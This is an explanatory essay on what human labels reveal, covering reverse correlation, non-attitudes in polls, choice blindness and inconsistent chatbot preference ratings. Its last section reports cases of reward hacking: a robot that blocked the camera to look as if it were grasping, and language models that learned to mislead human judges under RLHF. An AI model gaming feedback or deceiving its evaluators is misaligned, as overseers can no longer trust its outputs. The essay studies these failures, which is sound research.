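Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks, which gave their most useful result for predicting human answers. The other networks, like people, mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from standard networks. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of sound networks, people did well where other networks did well on average. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks. Feather and colleagues infer that much of what makes a late-stage metamer strange is specific to the network that produced it.

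People might have such peculiarities as well. This is hard to rule out because nobody can compute a metamer for a particular person's brain the way one can for a network. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have these peculiarities to the same extent, because fairly simple changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

The cross-network result suggests an easy way to screen inputs before asking people to label them. If several other networks can't recognise an input, people probably can't either. However, the correlation is between averages for whole stages of networks, so it may be much weaker for individual images. Networks can also share weaknesses that people lack, since standard perturbations often transfer from one network to another, while people who name the altered photographs mostly give the original answer.

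People's answers seem to depend more on whether an input contains features they use than on how far it is from a natural input. A photograph with a faint perturbation still contains the original object, so people still name it consistently, and only a sensitive comparison reveals a slight bias. Perturbations from robust networks add features of another category that people can use, and many people switch their answers to that category. Late-stage metamers of standard networks contain features that almost no observer except the network uses, so people guess. Collecting labels from several people would probably reveal the guessing, because they would disagree, but it might not reveal a perturbation that makes most people see a bird in a photograph of a dog.

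## What can be learned from labels on random noise?

Many late-stage metamers look like static to people, although Feather and colleagues adjusted each one to suit a network. Vision scientists also show people purely random static and ask whether it contains, say, a letter S. The correct answer is always no, so the labels carry zero mutual information about whether an S is present. Yet thousands of labels together can produce a recognisable picture of an S, which comes from the person who gave the labels.

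The method is called *reverse correlation*. The experimenter averages all the patterns that received a "yes", averages all those that received a "no", and subtracts one from the other, pixel by pixel:

$$\hat{t} = \bar{n}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{n}_{\text{no}}$$

The result, $\hat{t}$, is a *classification image*. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023) describes the model of the labeler behind this formula. The labeler has a *template* $t$, an internal picture of an S that gives each pixel a weight. She multiplies each pixel of a pattern $n$ by its weight, adds up the results along with some random error, and says yes if the total is high enough.

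### A letter with four pixels

A square of four pixels, each either dark (+1) or light (−1), has 16 possible patterns. One of them is an L, with three dark pixels and a light one at the top right. If we show someone the other 15 patterns and she says yes whenever at least three pixels match the L, she will say yes to four patterns, each of which differs from the L by one pixel.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
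|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "yes" pattern | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second "yes" pattern | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third "yes" pattern | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Fourth "yes" pattern | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average of the 4 "yes" patterns | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Average of the 11 "no" patterns | −0.27 | +0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Difference | +0.77 | −0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 |

The last row shows an L, although she never saw one. Her four "yes" answers were all wrong, but each was wrong about a different pixel, so averaging partly cancels the errors and keeps what the patterns share. If she had pressed keys at random, the two averages would have tended towards the same value, and their difference towards zero.

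### Why the difference estimates the template

The same thing happens with larger patterns if every pixel is independent random noise from a normal distribution. Scale the template $t$ to length 1, and split each pattern into the part that lies along $t$ and everything else. Under the model, only the first part affects her answer. The rest is unrelated to whether she says yes or no, so it averages to zero in both groups, and

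$$\mathbb{E}[n \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[n \mid \text{no}] = \big(\mathbb{E}[t\cdot n \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[t\cdot n \mid \text{no}]\big)\, t.$$

The bracket is just a positive number, so the expected difference is a scaled copy of the template.

This depends on the noise having no preferred direction. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) states the same condition for estimating what a nerve cell responds to. If a search had selected the patterns, as it does for fooling images that look like static, the averages could reflect the search as well as the labeler.

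It also takes a great many answers. Suppose the template weights $d$ pixels equally, and a perfectly consistent labeler says yes to half of $N$ patterns. The expected difference at each pixel is then about $1.6/\sqrt{d}$, while the random error there is about $2/\sqrt{N}$. The ratio of the two is

$$0.8\sqrt{N/d}.$$

With 1,000 pixels and 1,000 answers, the template is weaker than the error. With 20,000 answers, it is 3.6 times as strong as the error. Real labelers are less consistent than these figures assume. If the template accounts for only a tenth of the variation in a labeler's totals, she needs to give ten times as many answers for the same result.

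### Letters and faces in noise

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Gosselin and Schyns's *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003). Their observers looked for an S in white noise and firmly believed they saw one. According to Roop and colleagues, each participant judged 20,000 patterns, and an S emerged from every participant's answers. Gosselin and Schyns also blurred the results, which removes leftover noise but assumes that the template has no fine detail. In their second experiment, people saw a smile on a face.

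Smith, Gosselin and Schyns later used the method with whole faces. According to Discover, they told five volunteers that half of the random black and white grids they would see contained a hidden face. Each volunteer judged more than 10,000 grids, and overall they reported a face in 44%. None of the grids contained a face, and the volunteers were shocked to learn this afterwards. The classification images, reproduced on the blog cogsci.nl, show a reasonably clear outline of a face for each volunteer.

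Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, used many people instead of many trials. They showed 699 students the same 480 images of randomly placed dark blobs. The students first practised on images that contained faces or letters. These became harder to see until there were none. The students then reported a face or a letter on 32% to 36% of the pure noise trials, and most said afterwards that they were convinced some faces or letters had been there.

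The pooled face image from the first experiment didn't look much like a face. It had scattered dark patches, with more on the left. When Rieth and colleagues drew an oval on every image, a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth appeared. Without the oval, people probably found faces in different places, which would have blurred the average.

Rieth and colleagues excluded anyone who reported fewer than five targets in the noise. A few students had guessed that there were no targets and never reported one, so this rule removed the people whose labels were all correct. Excluding them was right for this purpose, because someone who always says no leaves no "yes" patterns to average.

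### Recognising real objects with labels on noise

A template that resembles the real object should be able to pick out that object in photographs. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*. They sampled noise in a *feature space*, where the numbers describe things like edges, shapes and colours, because random pixels hardly ever form anything like a car. An algorithm then converted each set of random numbers into an image. These images tend to contain vague shapes.

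For cars, the researchers generated 150,000 noise images and asked online workers whether each one showed a car. They paid 10 cents per 100 images, so one label for every image would cost $150. They occasionally included an easy example with a known answer, kept only the work of people who did well on these examples, and excluded the examples themselves from the calculation. They then averaged the feature vectors of the images labeled "yes", subtracted the average for those labeled "no", and used the result to rank real photographs.

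The table gives *average precision*, in percent, for features from a neural network. The score is high if the photographs that contain the object rank first. The last two columns are for ordinary classifiers trained on one or five real photographs of the object.

| Object | Chance | Labels on noise | One real photograph | Five real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7.3 | 27.5 | 11.6 | 37.8 |
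| Person | 32.3 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 70.1 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 50.1 |
| Bottle | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| Television | 2.6 | 23.8 | 38.6 | 66.7 |

The noise templates beat chance for all five objects, though only barely for bottles. They beat classifiers given one photograph of the object for three of the five. Classifiers given five photographs did better than the templates every time, even though the templates came from a huge number of labels. The comparison somewhat favours the photographs, because those classifiers also learned from the full set of photographs without the object.

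Combining the noise template with real photographs helped when photographs were scarce. Vondrick and colleagues trained classifiers whose direction in the feature space had to stay within 30 degrees of the template. With one photograph of a car, average precision rose from 11.6 to 29.0, only slightly better than the template alone. With five photographs it rose from 37.8 to 43.5, and for fire hydrants it didn't change.

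Vondrick and colleagues write that they made the templates without a dataset. The noise required none, but the network had learned its features from labelled photographs, so the features already contained some knowledge of objects before any worker answered. Vondrick and colleagues acknowledge this and give two reasons why it can't explain everything. The network had not been trained on fire hydrants, and the method also worked with an older, hand-designed set of features that involved no training. With those features, the template scored 27.0 for televisions and 15.9 for bottles, better than with the network's features.

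These results suggest that labels on meaningless inputs can still be informative. The workers knew what cars look like, and their mistakes were related to that knowledge, so their labels carried information about the target concept, although no label was evidence that a particular image showed a car.

They also reflected the workers' particular associations. The fire hydrant template tended to pick out red things, often people in red clothes. When Vondrick and colleagues asked for "sports balls", the average from workers in India was red and the average from workers in the United States was orange or brown. They suggest that the workers in India were imagining cricket balls and those in the United States basketballs or American footballs. This explanation is a conjecture, but both groups labeled noise from the same source, so a real difference between the averages must come from the labelers.

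### How much of the concept gets through

With people, it's hard to tell how much of what they know ends up in the template. Borji and Lin applied the method to a neural network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. They gave it a million images of white noise and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. But when they classified real digits by finding the average that matched best, they got only 25.8% right, compared with 10% by chance and 63.1% using averages of real digits.

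So even a million answers from an excellent labeler recovered only a small part of its ability. A template is a single fixed pattern of weights, but this network, like a person, uses a more complicated rule. A person can recognise a 7 that is shifted slightly to the left, while a fixed template may not match it.

Borji and Lin also repeated the test with logistic regression, a simpler classifier. Its averages didn't look like digits, but as templates they classified 47.6% of real digits correctly. Researchers therefore can't reliably judge how much information a classification image contains by looking at it.

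### Expectations and habits

A template estimated from noise may reflect the experiment as much as any lasting concept. The students in Rieth and colleagues' study had just practised on letters in the middle of the screen, and dark patches there later led them to report a letter. They had also been told to report a target about half the time, so the number of reports probably depended a lot on the instructions.

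Pressing "yes" too often, regardless of the pattern, only makes the template fainter, because the extra patterns average out. A habit that depends on the pattern does more harm because it becomes part of the template. For example, if someone says yes to whatever is darkest in the centre, the template will have a dark centre.

The method always produces a picture, even from random answers. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, warn that both researchers and independent raters can see meaning in such a picture. Brinkman and colleagues propose a measure called infoVal to help detect this problem. Consistent answers produce an image that differs more from a blank one, and infoVal compares the size of this difference with that found for simulated participants who answer at random.

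This test measures reliability, so it can't show whether consistent choices come from a concept or a habit. In Brinkman and colleagues' simulations, the consistent participants simply chose the brighter pattern. A real participant who did that when asked for the most trustworthy face would also get a high score. The documentation of rcisignal, a software package for these analyses, likewise treats validity, or whether the image reflects what the person had in mind, as a separate question.

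### Fewer trials and false positives

Twenty thousand trials can take one person weeks. Roop and colleagues propose to reduce the number of trials by assuming that the template is *sparse*, meaning that a few simple wave patterns are enough to describe it. Their method estimates the strength of each pattern and sets all but the strongest to zero. It works well if the template is sparse.

Social psychologists usually add the noise to a blurred photograph of a face instead. Each trial typically shows two copies of the face, one with a noise pattern added and the other with the same pattern subtracted, and the participant chooses the one that looks, for example, more trustworthy. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (2022), using a face reduces the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. However, the resulting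 image can only be a variation on that face.

These studies often have a second stage, in which other people rate the resulting images. *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) describes a 2008 study in which Dotsch and colleagues asked Dutch participants to choose the more Moroccan-looking face. Raters then judged the average image from more prejudiced participants more negatively than the one from less prejudiced participants.

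*Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues, including Dotsch, 2020) criticised this design. Suppose two groups of participants choose faces completely at random. Their average images will still differ slightly, and one may happen to look friendlier. If 500 raters see the same two images, most may agree about which is friendlier, and their agreement will count as strong evidence of a difference between the groups in a standard test. But all the raters are responding to the same accidental difference, so adding more of them doesn't help. Cone and colleagues estimated that about 66% of past research might have inflated false-positive rates, which does not mean that 66% of the findings are false.

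They recommend making a separate image for each participant, so that the analysis accounts for differences between participants. However, Schmitz and colleagues note that each person then has to complete 300 to 1,000 trials, and the images are still noisy. In *Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults* (2013), no pixel in any individual's image was statistically significant, and the researchers had to pool the images. Schmitz and colleagues address this by letting participants choose from 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time, which gives them a better chance of finding one that fits.

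Some researchers have defended group images. *How do people perceive listeners?* (2025) cites numerous studies in which an effect found with group images reappeared with images from smaller subgroups. This is good evidence for those effects, but not for studies that nobody has rechecked. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* (2021) compares the images pixel by pixel and argues that random differences would be unlikely to match both the researchers' predictions and the ratings. The pixel differences matched in two of its three studies and less well in the other, although the overall pattern held when the researchers combined all three.

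Other researchers have followed the recommendation. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations* (2026), a study of how people picture autistic men and women, based all its analyses on 527 images, one from each participant, and used the group averages only as illustrations.

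## Do people report preferences they do not have?

The students who saw faces in random blobs had been told to expect some, and polls can produce opinions in much the same way. A sincere person is usually the best authority on what she thinks, so polls seem safer than digit-labeling tasks, but her answer isn't evidence about her opinion if she has no view on the question. Political scientists call such an answer a *non-attitude*. Some researchers now suspect that the ratings used to train chatbots contain many non-attitudes.

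### Answers that change between interviews

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's first answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse suggested that many people had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer.

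He tested this with a simple model in which everyone either has a fixed opinion or tosses a coin at each interview. Suppose 20 people in 100 have fixed opinions. Of the 80 coin-tossers, 40 will change sides between the first two interviews and 40 will happen to give the same answer twice. The model predicts that those who changed sides will answer at random in the third interview. The 60 who didn't change include the 20 with fixed opinions, so the correlation between the group's second and third answers should be 20/60, or 0.33. On one question, about the government's role in electric power and housing, the model's predictions were almost exactly right. On the others, they were close enough to suggest that only a few people had really changed their minds.

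But the same answers could come from a population in which nobody tosses coins. Suppose half of the people lean towards yes and say yes 70% of the time, while the other half lean towards no and say no 70% of the time. About 42% will change their answer between any two interviews. Over three interviews, this population produces exactly the same mix of answers as one in which 16% have fixed opinions and 84% toss coins, so Converse's test can't distinguish the two. Yet when everyone leans one way or the other, every answer carries about 0.12 bits of information about the person's opinion, whereas most answers in the population with coin-tossers carry none.

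*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reanalysed the same interviews and rejected the view that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. One of its reasons was that a person's answers can vary over time even if she has an attitude.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Asking about an invented law avoids this problem, because nobody can already have an opinion on it. In 1980, Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about an imaginary "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with two bills that were real but so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. In both studies, the share fell to around one in ten when the interviewer first offered an explicit chance to say "no opinion". (An older story that 70% of the public had views on a "Metallic Metals Act" turned out to be apocryphal.)

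In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) repeated the experiment in Britain with two invented bills, the Monetary Control Bill and the Agricultural Trade Bill. Only 15% and 11% of people, respectively, took a side. Another fifth to a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", and many of them may have done so to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill. When the polling company YouGov later asked about the Public Affairs Act, 9% supported repeal and 9% opposed it (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*).

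Some results don't fit the idea that people answered at random, which would produce an even split. Among people who took a side on the Monetary Control Bill, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one. The Agricultural Trade Bill split people evenly overall, but Labour voters were significantly more likely to support it. Sturgis and Smith suspect that people took it to be about aid and debt in poor countries, a prominent political issue at the time, and gave their real opinion of that.

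People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to take a side, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. Interest had a stronger effect when the interviewer asked about it first. People who have just said they follow politics may feel they ought to have a view.

These answers therefore reflect party loyalties and what the bill's name suggests. Even a larger sample of them would not show whether people support the bill.

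The same thing can happen with real laws. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found that reported opinions on the USA Patriot Act, which most of the public knew little about, varied greatly with the wording of the question. People without an opinion seem to search the question for clues, but people who answer online may not make that effort. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) expected that with no interviewer present, most opinions on invented issues would come from quick, careless answering. If so, this matters for chatbot ratings, because many labelers also work online without an interviewer.

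### Preferences made on the spot

Unlike an invented law, a chatbot reply is something the labeler can read and react to, but she may not have had a preference before someone asked. Psychologists use the term *constructed preference* for one that a person forms while answering. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose option A over option B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Developers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about what the same person prefers, depending on whether they use choices or ratings.

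In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and people explained their choices by citing differences in quality that did not exist.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many gave reasons for choosing the face in front of them, and some mentioned features that only that face had. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

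Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar trick with chatbot replies. Fifty people compared pairs of replies, as in an ordinary labeling job. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. They objected in only 9% of cases. One participant chose a reply that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

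The participants made their original choices with both replies in view, and nothing in the experiment suggests that those choices were wrong, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. On the next page they saw only one reply and may have forgotten which one they had picked. Some participants who didn't object to the swap still gave justifications that fitted their original choice better than the swapped one. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that people were less confident about swapped answers even when they didn't notice the swap.

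How often people notice also depends on how the trick is done and how strongly they feel about the question. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of altered political answers in an experiment with paper forms and 41% in one on a computer. The study suggests that people more readily suspect a computer of malfunctioning than a paper form of changing by itself. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed people's answers to moral questions. People were more likely to notice if their original answer had been extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

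The replies in Wu's study came from an existing preference dataset. Participants' choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have matched 50%. But two people can disagree because they have different preferences, so this doesn't show that either lacks one. A more direct test would be to have one person judge the same thing twice.

### Two datasets of ratings

Few preference datasets include repeated judgments, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two in which the same person had rated identical or similar items. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 chatbot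 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Replies | Prompts |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median labeler's own rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

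Labelers may have had good reason for some of the differences in both datasets. In PRISM, the prompts were similar but the replies often differed, and someone who scores a good reply at 90 and a bad one at 40 hasn't contradicted herself. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply, and only 44 of those had replies from the same model.

An appendix to the same paper gives much larger numbers for PRISM, with 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Many of these pairs may be replies to a single prompt. PRISM participants saw up to four replies side by side at the start of each conversation, and four replies make six pairs that share a prompt. Participants were supposed to score those replies differently if they differed in quality.

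In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, and all 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of the four, both prompts asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, but one asked for much more graphic detail.

The other three pairs provide a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these comparisons. In the most extreme case, both prompts were requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safe limits by tampering with its boron controls. One person rated the prompt that mentioned ignoring alarms 100 and the prompt that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown 0.

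Either rating could be a slip, but the wording also changed the group's average score, which was 80 for the first prompt and 65 for the second. The first is a request for a rapid rise in reactivity, which sounds like sabotage, while the second is a request for maximum power output, which sounds a little more like engineering. People may have reacted to superficial wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they may have inferred different intentions. By contrast, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2.

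### Sorting the contradictions

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at the 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four classes.

| Class | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A stock reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
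| Constructed preference: depends on what comes to mind | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or a careless mistake | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeats the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

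These classes are useful because each calls for a different response. Developers might discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and fix the instructions or the interface where there are artifacts. If people's genuine preferences differ, developers could train a model to represent the differences instead of averaging them.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they say this selection prevents them from estimating how common non-attitudes are. The 57% in the table therefore doesn't apply to preference labels in general. Most of PRISM's 68,371 scored replies can't be tested this way because nobody scored the same reply twice.

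The classes also depend on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues, who considered what kind of content the reply contained, how good it was, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but this is weak support for the classes because the content had helped to determine them. The scores alone wouldn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. The researchers classed one person's scores of 100 and 50 for a polite "You're welcome" as a non-attitude, but classed another person's identical scores for cookbook advice, offered in reply to a request for a story, as a constructed preference. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

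Some of the non-attitudes may also have simpler explanations. The person who rated the greeting might have thought it was fine every time, but been unsure where "fine" belongs on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". It could be 100 because nothing is wrong with the reply, or 50 because nothing about it is special, though that wouldn't explain the 10. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scale adds some noise to each person's scores. They hid the numbers so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones, which also made it harder for people to be consistent.

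Some of the identical replies may have been on the screen together. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. A labeler who sees two identical replies with separate sliders is much like the people who compared identical stockings. If she scores them differently, she is making up a difference, because her opinion hasn't had time to change.

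### Removing the inconsistent labelers

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, leaving out the less consistent labelers reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They simulated panels of five labelers and counted scores above 50 as votes for "harmful".

To decide who was inconsistent, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each labeler and theme:

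$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of as many of her scores chosen at random}}$$

A low ratio means that the labeler gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio of 1 means that the theme made no difference to her scores. The average ratio was significantly below 1, so most labelers were at least somewhat systematic.

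The ratio is a seriously flawed measure of inconsistency because it compares scores for different prompts. Suppose one labeler scores four self-harm prompts 10, 40, 70 and 95, in order of severity, and another gives all four 95. If their other scores vary equally widely, the first labeler will have a much higher ratio, though she may just be paying more attention to what each prompt asks for. Li and colleagues generated prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so an attentive labeler should often give different scores within a theme. Filtering by this ratio could remove some of the most careful labelers.

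It could also help explain why labelers with low ratios gave higher harm scores. Someone who considers every mention of self-harm dangerous will have both a low ratio and a high average score. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that inconsistent labelers are too permissive, but there is no independent standard for checking which group rated the prompts correctly.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. According to the appendix, verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of the labelers voted, and on 11 prompts when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure may combine the two, since they add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. According to the abstract, filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings. Removing one half would shift the overall average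 by only about half as much.

Li and colleagues treat disagreement between labelers as a sign of differing values. In their analysis, labelers' traits and combinations of traits explained about 7% of the variation in scores, and features of the prompts explained 27%. Some of the disagreement is therefore systematic. But each person rated each prompt only once, so the data can't show how much of the rest comes from stable values and how much would change if the same people answered again.

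### Can developers ignore the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that developers already have suitable statistical tools, since a model of labeling can give each labeler her own error rate and each item its own difficulty. They reply that such a model still treats an answer from someone with no preference as a noisy measurement of a preference. This is their best argument, since no correction can recover a preference that doesn't exist. They also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, which standard noise models handle poorly. That argument is weaker because it relies on the ratio and because a model can easily include a term for labelers who are more lenient than others.

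Another objection is that the labelers weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. But people can pass every check and still lose concentration occasionally, especially when rating 150 prompts. Lapses may also be more common on dull content like greetings.

Averaging many people's labels largely removes the errors from random answers, but not the errors shared by people who construct their preferences from the same cue, as many may have done with the Monetary Control Bill.

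To test how much damage bad labels do, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels on comparisons and trained reward models on the result. With 30% reversed, the smaller of two models still chose the preferred reply in more than 61% of pairs. Labelers who guessed on 60% of the pairs would reverse about as many labels, since about half their guesses would be wrong. A reward model can apparently learn something even if most of its labels are non-attitudes, as long as those labels are random.

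However, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when Wu reversed only 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one. Wu then reversed the 30% of labels where the two replies had been closest in score, and the models learned almost nothing useful. People are most likely to lack a firm preference on these comparisons. But reversing all of these labels is much harsher than guessing, which would leave about half of them unchanged.

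Nobody has shown that finding and removing non-attitudes produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. A fair test would compare a model trained on the filtered labels with one trained on an equally large random sample. It would also need to measure quality by something other than the remaining labelers' ratings. Consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are right, so a model trained and tested on them would probably score better even if filtering had not improved it.

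## What happens to preference feedback when model outputs become strange?

The greeting that one labeler scored 10, 50 and 100 was ordinary text, but developers use preference feedback to change the model, and the changed model may produce outputs that no labeler has seen before. Some of these outputs are visibly broken, some are wrong but convincing, and some may be right even though people can't read them. Labelers judge the broken outputs well and the other two kinds much less well.

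### Summaries that only a reward model liked

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. They trained a reward model on labelers' comparisons of pairs of summaries. If $r(y)$ is the score that it gives to a summary $y$, this training reduced the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

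The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 2 points higher than another, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a labeler will prefer it.

The labels were good by the usual standards. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward model by training several language models, some lightly and some very heavily, to maximize the score from an early version of it. Labelers then compared the resulting summaries with ones the Reddit users had written. Light training produced better summaries. With heavier training, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their actual preference fell as the predicted preference rose.

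One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The overtrained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a demand to change some unspecified policy. Its summary of a post about a colleague who watched Netflix all day contained the same misspelled phrase, "stubbornly postponees".

The reward model failed here, not the labelers, much as AlexNet failed on fooling images. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, so people could understand enough to see how bad they were. The reward models in the study were also biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 63% of the time.

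Stiennon and colleagues normally limited such failures with a penalty. For each summary $y$ of a post $x$, they subtracted

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

from the score. The fraction compares how likely the trained model is to write that summary with how likely the original model was, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The examples above come from a model for which the average of this logarithm had reached 250. With natural logarithms, this means that its summaries were typically more than $10^{108}$ times as likely as they had been before training. Labelers had almost certainly never compared anything like them, so the reward model was extrapolating.

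Developers can fix this kind of failure by showing labelers the new outputs and retraining the reward model on their answers. Stiennon and colleagues say their method can repeat these steps. But this works only if labelers judge the new outputs correctly. In an earlier summarization project, labelers had preferred text copied from the original. They liked the trained model's summaries, but the researchers thought those summaries were fairly poor. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced the problem. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers in detail, answering their questions in a shared chat room, and monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers.

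### Movements that look right on camera

A well-trained labeler can still lack the information she needs. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. But when the goal was to grasp an object, the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

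The program tried out movements and repeated the kinds that people chose, and people chose clips in which the hand seemed to be around the object. Their choices were sensible, because a flat video gives little sense of depth. The program didn't need any idea of a camera or an audience to learn to produce such clips.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix was easy, but somebody first had to notice that the robot wasn't holding anything. With a long argument or a complicated program, it may be much harder to notice the mistake and to find a cue that helps people see it.

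### Answers that became harder to check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could count the labelers' mistakes.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five labelers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which takes most people well over ten minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. For each task, labelers judged both models' answers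 to 250 questions without knowing which model had written them.

Three training rewards imitated human approval. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues first watched people check programs and found that they write two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise.

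| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Labelers' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
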